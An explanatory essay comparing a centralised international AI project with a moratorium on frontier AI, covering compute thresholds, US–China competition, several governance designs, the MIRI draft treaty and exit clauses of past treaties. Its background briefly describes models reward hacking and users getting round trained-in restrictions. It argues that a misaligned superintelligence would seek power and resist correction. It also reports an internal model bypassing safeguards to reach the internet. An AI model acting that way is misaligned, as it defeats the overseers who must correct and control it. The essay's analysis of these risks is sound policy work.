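# One international AI project or a moratorium: which is safer, and which is easier to stop?

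## Background: frontier AI, alignment and the race between developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the research that extends them. About ten companies, nearly all American or Chinese, lead that research. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

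Some people who fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe want to pool frontier research in a centralised project, a single organisation that governments oversee. Others want a moratorium, a binding halt to AI development above a stated limit, with no developer exempt. The two camps share most of their worries but disagree about whether anyone should keep building frontier AI in the meantime.

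### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is made up of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt. An automated process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It feeds the model a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

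Developers first pre-train a model, mostly on text from the internet, and then post-train it on more specialised data. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. By this estimate, a rule that counted only pre-training would now miss most of the computing.

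Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips times the operations each chip sustains per second times the number of seconds. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for illustration, a thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Sixteen chips need about two years. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^24 FLOP, above which some rule applies.

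Chips are the input to AI development that governments can most easily count. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and a researcher can carry an algorithm abroad in their head. AI chips are specialised and expensive (sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025), and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues point out that the chips also come from a concentrated supply chain, where inspectors could track new ones from the start.

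Still, counting chips does not show who is using them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese developers rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such leasing. Algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^23 in two years, on a ninth of the chips. The improvement is uneven, and the transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year unless algorithmic research also slows.

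Once training ends, a model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model requires at least eight high-end chips by one account, and a working set-up needs 64 or more by another, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed ones by only four months on average since January.

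Without government help, companies that try to keep their model weights secret may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing them, according to a RAND Corporation report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The timing of a halt therefore matters. Until someone has trained a dangerous model, governments need only control training. After that, they must also control the running of every copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training a model.

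### The alignment problem

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. The problem arises because developers train models by selecting for good outputs. They cannot write a goal into the finished model, because nobody can read most of what its weights encode. Present models show the difficulty on a small scale. Some "reward hack", meaning they pass a developer's test in a way the developer did not want, and users can still word requests to get around the restrictions that companies train in.

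These failures are a nuisance, and developers correct them as they appear. The argument that a failure with superintelligence would be different runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would outdo people at all cognitive tasks, including those on which keeping control of it depends.
2. Present training methods give no assurance that its goals would match its developers' intentions.
3. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.
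4. So a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably seek power and resist correction, and by premise 1 it could well succeed.
5. Therefore developers cannot rely on fixing the problem after it first appears.

Scher and colleagues add that an AI system could cause human extinction, either to eliminate people who might build a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that developers may not be able to rely on trial and error, the usual way of making a technology safe.

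Trial and error can take place earlier, on weaker systems whose failures do no lasting harm, so the argument also needs the claim that weaker systems teach too little about stronger ones. On that point, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that it is often hard to tell whether results from less capable systems carry over, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only at levels of ability where recovery is impossible. A good record with today's models is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence, though neither point proves that the lessons will fail to transfer. Researchers have no consensus on how hard alignment will be, and Anthropic's stated range goes from very easy to impossible.

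Aligned AI could also end badly, because a system that does exactly what its owners intend will do harm if they intend harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. The possible causes they list include a group using obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, and a preventive war in which one state attacks another to keep it from getting AGI first.

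### The race

Press reports from the autumn of 2026 name five American and five Chinese competitors. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on the American side and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba on the Chinese side. Tom's Hardware adds Google and Xiaomi. Rankings change fast, with Kimi K3 falling from third in the world in July to ninth by the middle of September.

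Many of the people who run these companies say the technology is dangerous but build it anyway. Musk has indicated that he takes part because he believes it would be built without him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this reasoning, which they reconstruct as a prisoner's dilemma between two actors, A and B. In the dilemma, AGI means AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is a stricter definition than usual. Whoever controls it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The payoffs are as follows, and only their order matters.

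| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). B can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the table leaves out the dangers of racing to the racer. Racing makes war and takeover by misaligned AI more likely, and either would harm the winner too. Suppose that these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and of racing together from 2 to 1. Then A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is much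 more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, because restraint is stable once each side is confident that the other will hold back. Both proposals rely heavily on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, because restraint depends on that confidence.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a race to AGI, as they strictly define it, had begun. Even so, the fear of falling behind already shapes how companies discuss slowing down. In a September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that any slowdown in democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", by which he chiefly meant China. Qian quotes the passage and asks how large a lead would be enough, a question that nobody she spoke to in Washington could clearly answer.

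The US lead over China looks small when measured in benchmark scores and larger when measured in months. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cites analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who put the gap in early October 2026 at 3% of a benchmark score. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, although the lag was only about two months on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. In a later assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be similar overall to a model that OpenAI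 had released the previous December.

These numbers can be reconciled, because the best models score close together near the top of a benchmark, where a gap of a few points can represent many months of work. On the test that Bloomberg Intelligence used, only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on, which reduces the risk that an American agency favoured tests that suit American models. Months are the better unit for estimating how long one side could pause before the other caught up, and seven or eight months is a reasonable central estimate.

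It has become less clear whether the gap between Chinese and American models is closing. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the main disagreement as being about how quickly China was catching up. By late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a widely used index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could grow to nine months as chips became harder to rent. However, part of its evidence, the gap of six to seven months reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity tasks.

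Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and it is unknown how much further away superintelligence is. The six-month estimate may be too short. American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, though several Chinese companies dispute how much they owe to it. To the extent that the accusation is right, an American pause would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have no newer models to learn from. Qian adds that China is limited mainly by its supply of advanced chips, which an American pause would not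 increase.

### "Safer" and "easier to stop"

An arrangement makes AI safer if it reduces the chance of catastrophe, assuming development continues. It makes AI easier to stop if a halt is more likely to be called and more likely to last. A halt has to last because one that a single government can order quickly achieves little if a rival keeps developing AI.

Centralising AI development does not guarantee that it will be safer or easier to stop. If ten careless companies all trained their models in one data centre, where a single inspector could cut the power, development would be easy to stop but no safer than before. Suppose the ten then merged into one patient and careful laboratory, spread over ten countries, under a treaty that required every member's consent to a halt. Development would be safer but much harder to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project without enough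 caution and security could do more damage than the status quo.

The two properties can also pull against each other, as a little arithmetic makes plain. Let *h* be the chance that a halt comes in time and holds, *c* the chance of catastrophe if development continues, and *r* the smaller chance that remains under a halt. The overall risk is then

*h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *c*.

A safer arrangement lowers *c*, and one that is easier to stop raises *h*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 20%, *r* is 2% and *h*, the chance of a halt, is 50%. The overall risk is 11%. A new project then lowers *c* to 15% but gains so many backers that *h* falls to 10%. The overall risk rises to 13.7%, even though each year of work inside the project is safer than it would have been outside.

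## What a centralised international project is

Proposals for a centralised project differ in who governs it, whether it builds frontier models or only studies their safety, and whether its members ban comparable work everywhere else, which would make the project exclusive. Two plans with the same name can therefore have opposite effects on the number of developers in the race.

Some well-known plans would create an international research institute while companies went on building frontier models. Such an institute could do valuable research, but it would not centralise frontier AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly, and ITER, a 35-nation fusion experiment. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced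 models. Chatham House, a London policy institute, discusses a similar body with its own data centres, which would help researchers from countries short of computing power join work on AI risks.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the clearest example of an exclusive project. The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. States would create it by treaty, perhaps with the United States and China as its champions, and would promise early on that every other country could join. Governance is the vaguest part of the design because the paper gives no voting rules.

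The ban is more definite. Members would require cloud-computing companies on their territory to block any training run above a compute threshold, for which Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times that much. Members would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Because the rule would apply only in member countries, members would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to other countries. MAGIC would therefore be exclusive by law within member countries, but its exclusivity elsewhere would depend on how well these controls kept chips from outsiders.

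Hausenloy and colleagues call this ban a global moratorium, but it is not one in the strict sense because it exempts one developer, MAGIC.

MAGIC, the exempt developer, would also face limits. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known bounds. Its first goal would be a provably safe model that matches existing abilities. It would make its models more capable only after that, and slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. The early products would probably be narrow scientific systems, such as a successor to the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and all members would share the benefits.

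MAGIC's future would depend on how strictly its leaders applied the standard "provably safe". Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs, though they think such designs are possible in theory. If MAGIC's leaders insisted on proof and none ever arrived, MAGIC would stay stopped while everyone else was under a ban, and the world would in effect have a moratorium. If they settled for a weaker standard, MAGIC would become an ordinary laboratory without competitors. The proposal allows either outcome.

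*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* expressly sets aside political feasibility and the laws that a ban would need, but its conclusion sketches an order of events. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development would each pass a national ban, and those bans would become the basis of a treaty creating the consortium. In that sequence, MAGIC's supporters would have to win a halt before they could open their laboratory. *Taking control* (2023) also pairs a consortium of the same name with a global cap on compute, so that its researchers could study how to control powerful AI without racing anyone.

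### Intelsat for AGI: shared ownership with an American majority

The research organisation Forethought has worked out in much more detail how a centralised project could be governed. Its model is Intelsat, an international organisation that set up and managed a global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

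Intelsat allocated votes according to members' use of the system, which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block those decisions permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

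Intelsat covered every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, but its exclusivity was weaker than this suggests. The first agreements disallowed regional systems. The United States wanted to keep that ban, but the permanent agreements of 1973 included a procedure for setting up regional systems and capped the American vote at 40%. The Soviet Union had already launched a small rival network in 1971, and regional competitors followed in the 1980s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

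Forethought takes this history as proof that several countries can jointly build a strategically important technology while the United States keeps most of the control. But it also shows close allies loosening a ban on rivals after only nine years. The founders of an AI project would have a stronger reason to keep such a ban, since a second satellite network endangered nobody. They would also be more tempted to break away, because AGI would be worth far more than satellites, both commercially and militarily.

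Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. It defines AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. China could join later, and Forethought hopes that leaving Taiwan out of the founding group would make this more likely.

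Each member's votes would match its share of ownership. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have kept to the project's limits on training and have not attacked its members. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing what to align it with, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

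The two-thirds vote is a weaker check on the United States than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, at most 77% of shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would make up at least 67.5% of those voting shares, just over two thirds. The only remaining check would be the need for six founders' support, and the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits that condition from its voting rule.

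Forethought adds physical checks to the legal ones. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock the weights without six founders' consent.

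One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a fifth-degree polynomial curve. The project would choose such a curve so that its height at zero is the secret key, and give each founder a different point on it. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five could not, because curves through their five points can have any height at zero. This protects the weights in storage, but the project has to unlock them to run the model, and a government that seized the data centre while they were unlocked might get them.

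The kill switches are a defence against such a seizure by the United States. Forethought's author concedes that the US might not accept them and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owned.

The draft treaty is less exclusive than the proposal's summary, under which members would ban all frontier training outside the project. In the treaty, members could still train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could verify that they were not giving the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. They would need no approval below that limit, which is a thousand times MAGIC's. At the 10^15 operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would take nearly four months to reach it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 1/250 as much compute. Countries that kept to the limit without joining would get a share of the profits, access to some models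 and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that neither joined nor kept to the limit from AI-related trade.

The two projects would also use their monopolies differently. MAGIC would hold AI near its present level until someone could prove a stronger model safe. Intelsat for AGI would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but hopes that a large enough lead would let the project slow down, even for a few months at a time, when development became most dangerous.

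Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress. Its author tentatively favoured an international project and expected most of the gains to come from the project's monopoly and from keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. According to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition, the author has since become more hesitant, and now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own software development only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. Slower progress would leave more time to react without one, and companies that profited from alignment would need less outside pressure to work on it.

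### CERN for AI: one name, several plans

CERN has no legal monopoly on particle physics, so other countries may build their own accelerators, though few could afford one to match its largest. Most plans for a "CERN for AI" would likewise share funding between countries and leave rival developers free to continue.

The main European plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Member countries would have ultimate control of the institution. The first members would be European Union and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Two boards of independent experts would check whether the institution was keeping to its mission and how it scaled up and deployed its systems. It would build general-purpose models for fields where reliability matters. It should eventually be able to advance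 the state of the art in AI, though it need not do so at the start. At least a quarter of its staff and computing budget would go to basic research, including on how to interpret models.

The plan passes the governance and building tests but fails the exclusivity test. It aims to make Europe competitive and gives no reason to close other laboratories. Its proposed budget is €30–35 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to the think tank. An earlier report for the same think tank, by Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, also called for a pooled European effort to develop "world-class, trustworthy AI models". The European Commission's own initiative, RAISE, may turn out to be less focused than either, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*.

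The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint effort by countries it calls "bridge powers" and cites Airbus and CERN as precedents. France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom set up Airbus to compete with Boeing, partly because they did not want an American monopoly. Airbus succeeded by giving the industry another strong competitor.

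Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes something closer to a merger in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. His CERN for AI would bring companies and countries into one civilian project. It would first secure its chips and data centres and work on safety, then scale AI "well beyond human levels of intelligence", and finally distribute weaker versions around the world. Ideally, the United States would lead at the beginning, with China joining if the early work went well. Companies could commit gradually. For example, one might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also make pledges that took effect only once enough others had signed.

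In Brundage's version, competing with the project "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the coalition had got. Members would at first only watch outsiders, through surveillance and espionage. He expects the project's safety margin to come from its lead over everyone else, but acknowledges that the number and competence of outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down.

A plan with the same name can still be exclusive. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a design that would centralise frontier training in one facility under an international inspectorate. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power, and restrictions on chip imports would enforce the rule.

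### A national project

One government could also centralise frontier AI on its own. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hastings-Woodhouse examines how the United States might centralise AI safely, without taking a position on whether it should or will. In this design, Congress would empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models.

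Such a project might be the only one training frontier AI in its home country. The US Defense Production Act allows the president to compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government which used these powers to monopolise computing could in effect ban frontier training outside its project without nationalising any company. Lawyers might contest this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The powers would not stop developers in China.

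### Why exclusivity matters for stopping AI

The claim that pooling makes AI easier to stop depends on a simple argument:

1. To halt frontier AI, every frontier developer must stop.
2. One developer is easier to stop than many.
3. A centralised project leaves only one developer.
4. Therefore a centralised project makes frontier AI easier to stop.

Premise 3 is true only of an exclusive project, and only if its ban covers every country with a frontier developer. Of the ten leading companies, five are American and five are Chinese. A new European laboratory would raise the number of developers to eleven. An American project that absorbed or closed its domestic rivals would lower it to six. MAGIC would lower it to one, provided both the United States and China joined.

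Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 90% chance of obeying a call to halt, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 90% with one developer, 53% with six, 35% with ten and 31% with eleven. These percentages mean little in practice because real developers are not independent. They watch one another, and one government can give orders to several companies at once. But adding a laboratory still clearly makes a complete halt harder, because there is one more developer to stop.

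Projects without a ban could help less directly. A merger like Brundage's would absorb companies and so reduce the number of developers, but companies that stayed out could carry on during a halt. Forethought suggests that American allies might threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" to bring Washington into a joint project. The threat would work best if the allies never had to carry it out, because a rival programme would be one more developer to bring under the ban.

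The label "CERN for AI" is therefore a poor guide to whether a plan would make AI easier to stop. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, found 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label, according to a reply to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reply was written with the AI model Claude, so its summary of the catalogue warrants some caution. It lists four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a way to secure computing for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. Only the last could be exclusive, and only if its members added a ban.

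The table applies the three tests to the main designs. The last column starts from the ten leading companies and assumes each plan works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Who governs? | Does it build frontier models? | Does it ban comparable work elsewhere? | Frontier developers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Treaty members, ideally including the US and China | Yes, but it scales up only after proof of safety | Yes, above a suggested 10^24 FLOP | 1 |
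| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders and later members; the US has 52% of votes | Yes, up to superintelligence | Yes, above 10^27 FLOP without approval; trade penalties for non-members | 1 if China complies, 6 if not |
| One facility with an inspectorate | Participating states | Yes | In effect, through limits on chip imports | 1 if every major state signs |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A growing coalition of countries and companies | Yes, beyond human level | Not necessarily | Depends on who joins |
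| European CERN for AI | European states and trusted partners | Yes, eventually at the frontier | No | 11 |
| Bridge-power project | Its member countries | Yes | No | 11 |
| International AI Safety Project | An international research body | No | No | 10 |
| US national project | The US government | Yes | Possibly, but only at home | 6 |

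## What a moratorium is, and how it ends

Proposals for a moratorium differ in their scope (who must stop and which activities the halt covers), limit (how far development may go) and exit condition (what must be true before governments relax or end the halt). More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). "Global" specifies who would have to stop, but global moratoriums can still have very different limits and exit conditions.

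A moratorium can limit either what models can do or how much computing goes into them. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) proposes limiting ability by banning superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability, but they use a compute threshold as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

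The exit condition matters more when a moratorium limits compute as a stand-in for danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a limit that tracked the danger itself would not need relaxing. A compute threshold does need relaxing, because a training run that is reckless today might be safe once researchers have solved alignment.

### Pauses and bans

Companies have already paused on their own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed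 its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

This kind of voluntary pause is not a moratorium, because it covers one company and ends when that company chooses. It also has to be short. Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, and OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position.

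A fixed-term pause could bind every developer until an agreed date. This is simple, and nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, but the date does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Finke adds that developers who expect the pause to lapse would spend it preparing to scale up, and that lobbyists could organise around the renewal vote. Progress in algorithms could also make the restart abrupt. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 during a five-year pause. The real figure would probably be smaller, since researchers could not test their ideas on large models, but developers would still resume with much better methods.

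A ban that lasts until certain conditions are met ties its end to its purpose. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a looser arrangement, in which AI could exceed human intelligence in steps and developers would need new safeguards before each one. Any such condition is difficult to apply because someone has to judge whether developers have met it, and Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far beyond people an AI system may go before it should face restrictions.

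Others would ban some levels of ability permanently. Finke gives the example of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. A treaty like this would contain no exit condition, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the parties to any treaty can end it if they all agree. A party may also be able to leave if circumstances change so fundamentally that its reasons for consenting no longer hold. Finke thinks this would be most likely if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

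### The MIRI draft

The most complete draft of a moratorium is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Its premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

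The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other powerful states could join the council later. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In an emergency, the body's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

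The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and developers would have to report them in advance and give officials access to the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve each run in writing at the training site, so either government could block one anywhere in the coalition. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

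Scher and colleagues set the upper limit slightly below the computing used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. By then, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Nobody can withdraw the open-weight models among them, but governments can try to stop people from improving them. The draft therefore prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and counts any further training of an older model as post-training. This rule matters more now that post-training takes up so much of the leading companies' computing.

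Anyone whose cluster has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it at a declared site open to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them under the scheme. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

The chip limit is meant to slow illegal training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, they would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. The limit is therefore a much weaker barrier to illegal post-training than to training a large model from scratch.

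Better algorithms would erode these limits, so the draft also restricts research on several subjects:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across sites to avoid monitoring
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

Officials would prohibit some of this research and monitor the rest. Member states could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research.

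People could still use existing models, including today's chatbots, and factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked them. Researchers could develop AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could also allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations. The draft still counts as a moratorium because these exemptions depend on what a model is for, and any developer could apply for one.

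Letting people keep running existing models now looks riskier than it did when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves. According to Business Standard, the evaluation group METR had found by November 2026 that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them. An agreement signed today might therefore need to restrict what people use existing models for. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model.

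The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might last decades, and they suggest that the conditions for lifting it may include:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over several years, of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
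- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, but these are suggestions in the discussion accompanying the draft. None of the draft's 15 articles contains a test for ending the halt.

The articles do establish who could end the halt. The technical body could raise the compute thresholds if neither the United States nor China objected, and the council could amend any article by consensus. All members would attend a review conference every three years, but those outside the council could only recommend changes. As long as the council had only two members, they could agree to lift the halt over everyone else's objections, and either one could keep it in force.

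Leaving open the conditions for ending a moratorium has some merit, because anyone who wrote a detailed test for safe superintelligence today would be guessing. But it also makes the agreement harder to sign. A government would be giving up the possible benefits of more advanced AI without knowing what conditions would let development resume, and its main rival could veto those conditions.

### How past treaties end

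Finke looked for a model in eight sets of earlier weapons and environmental agreements. None states criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Most of their exit clauses cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Agreement | Duration | How a member may leave | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member gives notice | Two years' notice, with no reason needed | Several members broke its terms or spirit, and Japan gave notice |
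| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now unlimited | After "extraordinary events" | North Korea withdrew in 2003, though many members do not accept the withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | After "extraordinary events" | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | After "extraordinary events", with three months' notice | Nobody has left, but the US and Russia accuse each other of violations |
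| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on the ozone layer | No end date | After four years, with one year's notice | Nobody has left |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | After "extraordinary events", with six months' notice | Later treaties replaced it, and the last of them has expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | No end date | After three years, with one year's notice | The United States has given notice twice |
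| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | After "extraordinary events", with 12 months' notice | Nobody has left, and no nuclear-armed state has joined |

Most of these treaties do not need a test for when they should end. Governments that give up biological weapons do not expect to want them back once some problem has been solved. A moratorium on AI "until it is safe" does need such a test, because its supporters intend it to end. Its drafters can copy the withdrawal clauses from older treaties, but they will have to devise the test themselves.

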